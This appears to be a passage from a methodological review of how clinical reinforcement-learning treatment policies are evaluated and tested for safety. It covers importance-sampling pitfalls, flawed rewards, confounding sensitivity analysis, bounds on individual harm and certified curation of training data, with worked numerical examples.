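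Spear and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance came from bias or noise. Their model of clinicians' choices might be wrong, which would bias any estimate that uses it, or the weights might vary so much that the check would fail even with a correct model. When they shrank the training data to the size of the test data, the number of improved steps fell to match the number in the test data, so noise explains at least part of the result.

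The cutoff used by Spear and colleagues makes their check harder to interpret. Earlier researchers accepted a difference of up to 0.25 standard deviations between groups. Spear and colleagues instead divided the difference by its standard error but kept the 0.25 cutoff, acknowledging that it might not apply. With perfectly balanced groups and a normal distribution, that ratio averages about 0.8 and falls below 0.25 only a fifth of the time. If one patient's weight is far larger than all the others, the ratio is close to 1 regardless of how well the groups match. The measured values settled near 1 at later steps, so they are weak evidence of either balance or imbalance.

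The paper also presents balance as a test for hidden confounding, but it can't serve as one in general. Suppose the source of infection influences treatment and survival but is missing from the records. Weights based on the correct treatment probabilities given the recorded factors will balance those factors but can leave the source of infection as unbalanced as before.

### What four-hour averages hide

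Many studies group hospital records into fixed time steps before learning starts. If a patient's mean blood pressure is 50 for one hour and 80 for the next three, the four-hour average is 72.5, which does not show the dangerous hour. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, tested how this grouping affects a policy once it is in use.

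They used two simulators, which let them run every policy and measure its actual performance. In one, an agent crosses a grid without touching lava. In the other, the policy sets the insulin infusion rate for simulated type 1 diabetes. An expert policy that made decisions at irregular intervals generated the data. They trained the same algorithms on three versions of these data: the original records, a copy averaged into fixed windows (two or four hours long for diabetes), and a copy that logged a decision at every ten-minute step, even when the expert had left the dose unchanged.

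In the diabetes simulator, conservative and implicit Q-learning clearly outperformed the expert when trained on the original records. They did worse with a decision at every step, worse still with two-hour averages, and worst with four-hour averages. In the grid, only policies trained on the original records improved on the expert.

FQE did not reveal the damage to policies trained on averaged diabetes data. It predicted that they would perform 1.5 to 3 times as well as the policy that had produced the data, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. When the team ran them, they only matched that policy or did worse. FQE's predictions were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the other two copies of the data.

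Averaging creates doses that nobody gave and can reverse the order of events. In one simulated patient, insulin rose in response to a meal, but in the two-hour averages it appeared to rise before the meal. A model trained on such records learns the wrong cause for the change in blood sugar. FQE repeated the error because it used the same averaged records. Testing on held-out patients would not help if the analyst averaged their records the same way, and a bootstrap interval would still be around the wrong value.

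It isn't clear how large this problem is in hospital data. The simulators have few measurements, the insulin doses are continuous, and Frost and colleagues did not test importance sampling. They also changed two things at once, because the policies trained on the original records used a semi-Markov model, which accounts for the length of each interval. They recommend this model for clinical data. It addresses the timing of decisions but can't recover information that clinicians never recorded.

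### Never treating the sickest patients

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) describe how a terrible policy can score well in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. Clinicians rarely leave critically ill sepsis patients untreated. A policy that never treats such patients therefore conflicts with the logged treatment of nearly all of them, and their weights fall to nearly zero. Most deaths occur among these patients, so most of the deaths barely affect the estimate.

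They support this with an argument rather than an experiment. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are stable, clinicians leave them untreated, and 760 survive. The other 200 are critical, clinicians treat all of them, and 100 survive. If a policy treated nobody, all 200 critical patients would die.

| | Survival |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, observed | 86% |
| Policy of treating nobody, true value | 76% |
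| Policy of treating nobody, weighted importance sampling | 95% |

The estimate is 760 out of 800, or 95%, because only the stable patients have any weight. Its lower confidence bound is about 94%, so the policy easily passes a test against the clinicians. Ten times as many patients would only raise the bound. The average weight does reveal the problem, since it is 0.8 instead of about 1. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same effect in real sepsis records, where a policy of never treating anyone looked better than the physicians.

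The few critical patients whom clinicians leave untreated may be unusual. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that families sometimes decide to stop aggressive treatment, and the training data did not record those decisions. Such patients die for reasons that have little to do with what treatment would have achieved, so withholding a drug looks deadlier than it is. The team's learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death, while clinicians gave them about 40% of the time and much less often in the last ten hours. The researchers did not conclude from this that the clinicians were wrong.

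### Random policies and faulty rewards

An easy way to test an evaluation is to apply it to a policy that no sensible person would use. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that many studies of treatment policies had not done this. They compared ten policies on sepsis data with nine evaluation metrics, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The policies included one that chose treatments at random, one that gave no drugs and one that always gave the maximum dose.

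Under some combinations of reward and metric, the random policy beat policies trained by reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues argue that when a naive policy outperforms clinicians, the evaluation metric may be at fault. Later work supports this. In the 2025 study by Matsson and colleagues, the random policy had the highest estimated value, but the importance weights showed that this estimate depended on one or two patients. The 2026 simulations of averaged data also found large errors in FQE, which does not use importance weights.

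Two of the rewards that Luo and colleagues compared have faults of their own, which a test on returns would carry over into its verdict. One gives +15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller amounts along the way for changes in organ function and in lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. The lactate term at each step is

$$-2\tanh(v_{t+1} - v_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the lactate level. The function tanh flattens out at 1, so a large sudden rise costs hardly more than a moderate one. If lactate jumps by 4 units in one step, the patient loses 2.0 points. If it then falls by half a unit in each of the next eight steps, the patient earns 7.4. Lactate is back where it started and the return has gone up by 5.4, ignoring discounting, which is almost a fifth of the difference between death and survival.

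Another reward subtracts an early-warning score between 0 and 1 at every step, and one more point if the patient dies. A patient who survives 18 steps with an average score of 0.3 has an undiscounted return of −5.4. One who dies after two steps with an average score of 0.8 has a return of −2.6, so the quick death counts as the better outcome. A policy could have a higher true value under this reward and kill more patients. A better estimator would not fix this, because the error is in the reward.

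### Keeping policies close to current practice

Developers can limit some of these errors by penalising a policy for departing from what clinicians do. Luo and colleagues describe a common version, which maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

on average over the states. Here $q$ is the estimated return from each action, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each of the clinicians' probabilities by $e^{q(s,a)/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

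Suppose clinicians give a treatment to 1% of patients in some state, and the model estimates survival at 90% with it and 80% with the alternative. The policy then gives it to 2.7% of patients if $\tau$ is 0.1, and to 60% if $\tau$ is 0.02. A treatment that clinicians never gave keeps a probability of zero, so the penalty prevents completely unsupported actions as long as the estimate of clinicians' behaviour is right. The penalty also keeps the weights more even, which makes the policy easier to evaluate.

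It doesn't remove confounding, and even a policy that exactly matches the clinicians' treatment probabilities can do worse than they do. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with identical records, half bleed easily, which clinicians notice at the bedside but don't record. Clinicians withhold an anticoagulant from these patients and give it to the rest, and 90% of each group survive. The learned policy uses only the records, so it gives the drug to a random half of the 1,000 patients.

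| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who bleed easily | 70% survive | 90% survive |
| Other patients | 90% survive | 80% survive |

Under the policy, survival would be 80% in the first group and 85% in the second, or 82.5% overall, which means 7.5 more deaths per hundred patients than under the clinicians. Yet in the records each treatment has a probability of one half under both policies, so every weight is 1. The estimated difference and its standard error are both zero, and the policy would pass a non-inferiority test at any margin.

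A rule that only occasionally overrides the clinician's actual decision has a firmer guarantee. If it overrides decisions for at most 5% of patients and doesn't change anyone else's care, it can cause or prevent at most five deaths per hundred patients, whatever is missing from the records.

### How strong an unrecorded factor would have to be

Since no test can rule out unmeasured confounding, analysts can instead calculate how much of it would overturn the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose 100 patients received the treatment a policy recommends, all with equal weights, and 86 of them survived, compared with 80% under clinicians. Now suppose an unrecorded factor means that each true weight could be larger or smaller than the estimated one by a factor of up to $\Gamma$. In the worst case, all the survivors should have counted for less and all the deaths for more:

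$$\frac{86/\Gamma}{86/\Gamma + 14\,\Gamma} = \frac{86}{86 + 14\,\Gamma^2}$$

This falls to 80% when $\Gamma$ is about 1.24. If the weights could be wrong by a quarter, confounding might explain the entire apparent advantage, even before the analyst allows for sampling error.

Long stays make the result much more fragile, because errors in the weights multiply. With 18 decisions, a 1.2% error in each weight is enough to reach a combined factor of 1.24. Sensitivity analysis is therefore more useful for policies with one or two decisions than for hourly dosing.

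Another common summary is the E-value. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio $RR$:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

An observed ratio of 1.5 gives an E-value of 2.4. The stroke study reports an E-value of 18.37 for its gain of 0.0101. A value that high would make confounding by an unrecorded factor very implausible, but the study concludes that E-values do not capture confounding that works through the reward.

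A simpler explanation is that the E-value is wrong. The researcher calculated the risk ratio as the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error. Dividing by the standard error measures the estimate's precision rather than the size of the effect, so the result grows with the amount of data. The study's alternative calculation, which treats the 15 cross-validation estimates as independent, gives an E-value of 302 for the same gain. The usual conversion for a continuous outcome divides the difference by the outcome's standard deviation, which was 1.7 points of disability. A gain of 0.06 points then corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. By that measure, a very weak unrecorded factor could account for the whole improvement.

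Sensitivity analysis doesn't measure how much confounding there is, so someone has to judge whether a factor of 1.24 is plausible. Recorded variables can guide that judgment. If leaving lactate out of the model of clinicians' choices changes many weights by more than a quarter, an unrecorded variable of similar importance could do the same.

### Agreement between estimators and data from elsewhere

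Comparing estimators with different weaknesses can reveal their errors. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from FQE by 0.055 under the standard reward. That difference was eight times the reported gain and should have been reason enough not to believe it. After the reward correction, the two estimates differed by 0.007, which met the study's criterion of 0.02. But agreement is informative only if the tolerance is small compared with the effect, and this criterion was nearly three times the original gain. The remaining difference was also twice the corrected gain.

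If estimates from different methods disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may agree only because the methods share an error. In the bleeding example above, importance sampling, an accurate FQE model and a doubly robust estimator would all give the two policies the same estimated value, because the data don't record which patients bleed easily.

The same limit applies to newer estimators. They can make better use of the records, as FQE did when Frost and colleagues kept the original timing of decisions. But the expert in their simulator was a computer policy that presumably acted only on recorded measurements. Clinicians also act on what they see and hear at the bedside, so accurate predictions in the simulator don't show that FQE would be as accurate in a hospital.

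External data help most with errors specific to one dataset. They can reveal that a policy learned one hospital's habits or that a team selected it because of a lucky estimate, as the insulin policy's smaller advantage in other hospitals suggests. They help much less when the bias is the same everywhere. If doctors in every hospital treat sicker patients more aggressively and record severity incompletely, the external estimate will be wrong in the same direction as the original. A hospital with different treatment habits is therefore a better check than a similar one.

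Differences between hospitals can also mislead. Across the 20 hospitals in the stroke study, the policy's estimated advantage was larger where physicians agreed with it less often (correlation −0.50, p = 0.027), as one would expect if the policy were better than the physicians. But with the fully corrected reward, the correlation was −0.03.

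## Average return and harm to individuals

A test of mean return can't establish that a policy is safe. A policy that does no worse than clinicians on average may still cause rare but severe outcomes more often, do worse for one group of patients, harm people who would have recovered under the clinicians, or recommend something that no doctor should do.

In this invented population, the policy would save 20 more patients per thousand overall but 20 fewer of the older ones:

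| Patients | Number | Clinicians save | Policy would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 800 | 640 (80%) | 680 (85%) |
| 75 and over | 200 | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 820 (82%) |

With enough data, this policy would pass even a superiority test. To protect the older patients, the analyst can run a non-inferiority test in each age group and approve the policy only if it passes both. The null hypothesis is that the policy is worse by at least the margin in at least one group. The tests need no correction for the number of groups, because a policy that is too harmful in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test.

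Requiring a policy to pass in every group reduces power. If a good policy has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Estimates for small groups are also less precise. If returns are equally variable, the standard error for the 200 older patients is about 2.2 times that for the whole population.

### Bounds on the whole distribution of returns

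Severe outcomes lie in the lower tail of the returns, so a test for them has to look beyond the mean. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the share of trajectories that would have a return of $\nu$ or less under the learned policy:

$$\hat F(\nu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \nu\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \nu\}$ is 1 if the observed return $G_i$ is at most $\nu$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the usual importance weight. The method calculates a confidence interval for the share of returns at or below $\nu$ at several values of $\nu$, dividing the 5% error rate among the intervals. The true share can't fall as $\nu$ rises, so the intervals can be joined into a band that contains the whole distribution with at least 95% probability.

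Suppose returns range from 0 to 100, and the band's upper limits are 10% for the share of patients with a return of 20 or less and 40% for the share with a return of 50 or less. In the worst distribution that fits these limits, 10% of patients have a return of 0, 30% have just over 20, and 60% have just over 50. This gives lower bounds of 36 for the mean, 50 for the median, and 10 for the average among the worst-off fifth of patients, a measure called the conditional value at risk. All three bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

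To test for severe outcomes, the analyst can take as the null hypothesis that at least 5% of patients would have a return of 20 or less, and reject it if the band's upper limit at a return of 20 is below 5%. Here that limit is 10%, so the policy fails the test.

The guarantee requires independent trajectories, a logging policy that could have taken any action the learned policy might take, and the exact probability of every logged action, so it does not strictly hold for hospital records. In simulations that included insulin treatment, bounds on tail averages needed more data to become tight than bounds on the median. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter but lack the guarantee.

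Severe outcomes that are missing from the data add nothing to $\hat F$, which makes the policy look safer than it is. An analyst can avoid this by calculating a lower bound on the share of good outcomes and subtracting it from 1, which in effect counts missing outcomes as bad.

### A limit on the next person's loss

*Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for single decisions that uses losses, where higher is worse. It calculates a limit $\ell_\alpha$ that the next person's loss under the policy will exceed with probability at most $\alpha$. The method allows for some error in the estimated action probabilities.

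Suppose an analyst approves the policy only if $\ell_\alpha$ is no higher than some acceptable loss $c$. This amounts to testing the null hypothesis that the next person's loss will exceed $c$, and the probability of approving the policy and then seeing such a loss is at most $\alpha$. That probability averages over possible datasets as well as people, so this guarantee is weaker than 95% confidence that a given share of the population is safe.

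The user chooses a factor $\Gamma$, as in the sensitivity analysis above, but here it limits the error in the odds of each logged action, not in the weight. If the estimated probability of an action is $\hat p$ and the policy would always choose it, its weight lies between

$$\underline W = 1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline W = 1 + \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right).$$

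The method gives every small loss its lowest possible weight and every large loss its highest. Half of the data provides an upper bound $\overline w$ on the next person's weight, and the other half provides a cautious estimate of the share of people with a loss of at most $\ell$:

$$\frac{\sum_{L_i \le \ell}\underline W_i}{\sum_{L_i \le \ell}\underline W_i + \sum_{L_i > \ell}\overline W_i + \overline w}$$

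For example, suppose clinicians give a treatment to half their patients, and 90 of 100 treated patients have a loss below the limit. With $\Gamma = 1$, every weight is 2 and the share is $180/(180+20+2)$, or 89%. With $\Gamma = 2$, the weights range from 1.5 to 3 and the share falls to $135/(135+30+3)$, or 80%. The method lowers these figures slightly because $\overline w$ is an estimate.

In simulations where confounding changed the odds by a factor of 2, the limits held when Ek and colleagues set $\Gamma$ to 2 or 3 but failed when they set it to 1. But a high $\Gamma$ can make the result useless. In the hardest simulation, with $\Gamma = 3$, the method gave a finite limit for only a little over 60% of people.

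The team also compared mercury levels in the blood of 1,107 Americans who ate either a lot of seafood or very little. If all women ate a lot of seafood, their estimated average would be 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guideline of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But the method could certify only that at least about 80% of women would stay below 8 with $\Gamma = 1$, and about 50% with $\Gamma = 3$. If all women ate very little seafood, the certified share was about 95% at each value of $\Gamma$. The result for $\Gamma = 3$ means that the data cannot rule out that half of the women who eat a lot of seafood exceed the guideline, not that half of them do.

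### Why the records cannot show who was harmed

A limit on losses doesn't show whether the policy caused them. A patient who dies under the policy might also have died under the clinicians' care, and the records never contain both outcomes for the same person.

The records limit how many people the policy could harm. In the population above, 180 patients would die under the policy, and at most all 180 are people whom the clinicians would have saved. The policy would save 20 fewer older patients than the clinicians would, so it must harm at least 20 of them, but it may harm nobody under 75. The number harmed is therefore between 20 and 180 per thousand. Without the patients' ages, the lower bound would be zero, because overall survival rises under the policy.

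Data on more patients would not narrow this range, since it follows from exact survival rates, but recording more about each patient may help. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest bounds that the recorded characteristics allow, along with confidence intervals that remain valid, though conservative, when the underlying prediction models are wrong. It argues that an average effect of zero does not justify calling a change harmless.

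The upper bound can also be very pessimistic. If a hospital replaced a drug with an identical copy and 80% of patients survived on either, the bound would still allow for harm to as many as 200 patients per thousand. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) treats choosing a policy under a harm limit as a decision under partial identification, meaning that the data only narrow the answer to a range. Such a limit can rule out policies that harm no one.

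### Testing whether treatment would harm the next person

In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) run a test for each new person. The null hypothesis is that treatment would harm this person, meaning that the outcome would be bad with treatment and good without it. The policy treats the person only if the test rejects the null.

Nobody in the data is known to have been harmed, so the method counts everyone who might have been. These are the treated people with bad outcomes and the untreated people with good ones. For each kind of person, it uses only the treated or only the untreated, whichever group the prediction model expects to contain fewer such cases. It then ranks people by predicted benefit relative to possible harm and calculates

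$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of possibly harmed people who rank at least as well as the new person}}{1 + \text{number of people in the comparison set}}.$$

If three possibly harmed people in a comparison set of 199 match or outrank a new person, the new person's p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. This is below the 2.5% limit, so the policy gives the treatment. If ten do, the p-value is 11/200, or 0.055, and the policy withholds it. Ranking a new case among old ones in this way is called a conformal method, and it requires that the new person come from the same population as the others.

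The probability that the policy treats the next person and harms them is at most the chosen limit. With a limit of 2.5%, the policy is expected to harm at most 25 of every thousand people. The thousand includes people the policy leaves untreated, so a policy that treats only 5% of people could harm half of those it treats and stay within the limit. An extension of the method applies the limit within a subgroup by comparing its members only with each other.

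In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the prediction models are wrong. With observational records, it holds only approximately and in large samples. It also requires no unmeasured confounding and an accurate model of either who received treatment or the outcomes. In simulations where both models were wrong, harm could exceed the limit, but only moderately. The method covers only a single yes-or-no treatment with a good or bad outcome, so it does not apply to hourly dosing.

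Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation. The comparison group had a neutral conversation with the chatbot.

| Policy for 667 people | Treated | Estimated upper bound on harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
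| Conformal method | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

The paper's conclusion that treating everyone violates the 2.5% limit rests on weak evidence. The 3.9% figure estimates the most harm compatible with the data, not the actual harm, and it is only about 1.3 standard errors above the limit. The experiment showed that the method kept most of the benefit while withholding treatment from 62 people.

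### Dangerous doses and the AI Clinician

Some unsafe behaviour is visible in the recommendations themselves. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked the AI Clinician's doses against four hazards they had defined from expert opinion and the medical literature. They used 984,269 decision points from intensive-care records.

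| Scenario | Unsafe decision | Decision points at risk | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no vasopressors and little or no fluid despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | no fluids despite low pressure in both the arteries and the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | maximum fluids despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

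For each scenario, the null hypothesis was that the AI Clinician and the human clinicians make unsafe decisions at the same rate. With $N$ decision points at risk and an average rate of $\hat p$, the test statistic was

$$z = \frac{\hat p_{\text{AI}} - \hat p_{\text{human}}}{\sqrt{2\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/N}}.$$

The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions in scenarios A, B and D (p < 0.05), and the results held across a range of blood-pressure cutoffs. The difference in scenario C was not significant. Because scenario C had only 661 decision points, the rates would have had to differ by about 5 percentage points to be significant, compared with 0.8 in scenario A, so the result for C is only weak evidence that the rates were equal.

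The p-values are probably too small because many decisions come from the same patients. The formula also treats the two sets of decisions as separate samples, although both concern the same decision points. A paired test would use only the points where the AI Clinician and the human clinicians differed.

An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't estimate returns. The analyst only looks up what the policy recommends in each recorded state, without importance weights or a model of outcomes. The resulting counts of unsafe doses are much more credible than the same study's off-policy estimates, which were 99.5 for the AI Clinician and 0 for the clinicians. If survival and death scored +100 and −100, as in the sepsis study of Gottesman and colleagues, those estimates would mean that nearly everyone would survive under the AI Clinician and only about half would under the clinicians.

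But a policy with fewer flagged doses does not necessarily reduce deaths, and Festor and colleagues did not assess the outcomes of the flagged decisions. Some of those decisions may have been correct, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage and may leave low pressure untreated at the end of life. The recorded states also arose under the clinicians' care, so the test would not count the additional cases of low blood pressure that might occur under a policy that gave less fluid.

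The team then retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. In the training data, clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929. The retrained version's count was 12% lower than the clinicians', but still high for decisions that the team calls obviously dangerous. If an action is forbidden, developers can block it in software and don't need a statistical test to show that the system never recommends it.

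### Certifying the training data

Developers can also screen the data before a policy learns from it. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select the safer trajectories from a dataset and train a policy to imitate them. A trajectory is unsafe if its total cost, such as the cost of entering hazardous areas, exceeds a budget. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on pairs of short clips, each labelled only with which clip is safer, and use it to score every trajectory.
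2. Draw 200 trajectories at random and label each as within or over budget.
3. Starting with the highest-scoring 15% of the dataset, test whether the selection is clean enough.
4. Lower the cutoff step by step until a test fails, and keep the last selection that passed.
5. Train the policy to imitate the selected trajectories.

The null hypothesis in each test is that the unsafe share of the selected trajectories is greater than $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 25% and a 10% error rate, about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories would fall in the first selection, and the test would pass if at most four of them were unsafe. If the first test fails, the procedure issues no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead.

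The test is exact and makes no assumptions about confounding or support, because it relies only on an audit of a random sample from a fixed pool. However, it requires correct labels. In the experiments these came from the simulator's cost function, so the study doesn't show how well human judges would do.

The guarantee covers the selected data, not the policy trained on them. The resulting policies' average cost stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated robot tasks, but the procedure issued a certificate on only four. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, under the 25% limit, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even when every unsafe trajectory was removed, leaving only those within budget, the trained policies exceeded the budget on three of the 15 tasks. Haroon and Fleming attribute this partly to imitation errors and partly to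 trajectories that were only just within budget.

As with the policy tests above, the 10% error rate is a share of all runs, including those that issue no certificate. On one task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were false.

Clean data can still help. One method had exceeded the budget by nearly half on two navigation tasks. On certified selections, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs, which covered those tasks and two others. From counts of over-budget episodes in the simulator, the researchers estimated that their policies had a 22% probability of exceeding the budget, compared with 63% for policies that imitated all the data.
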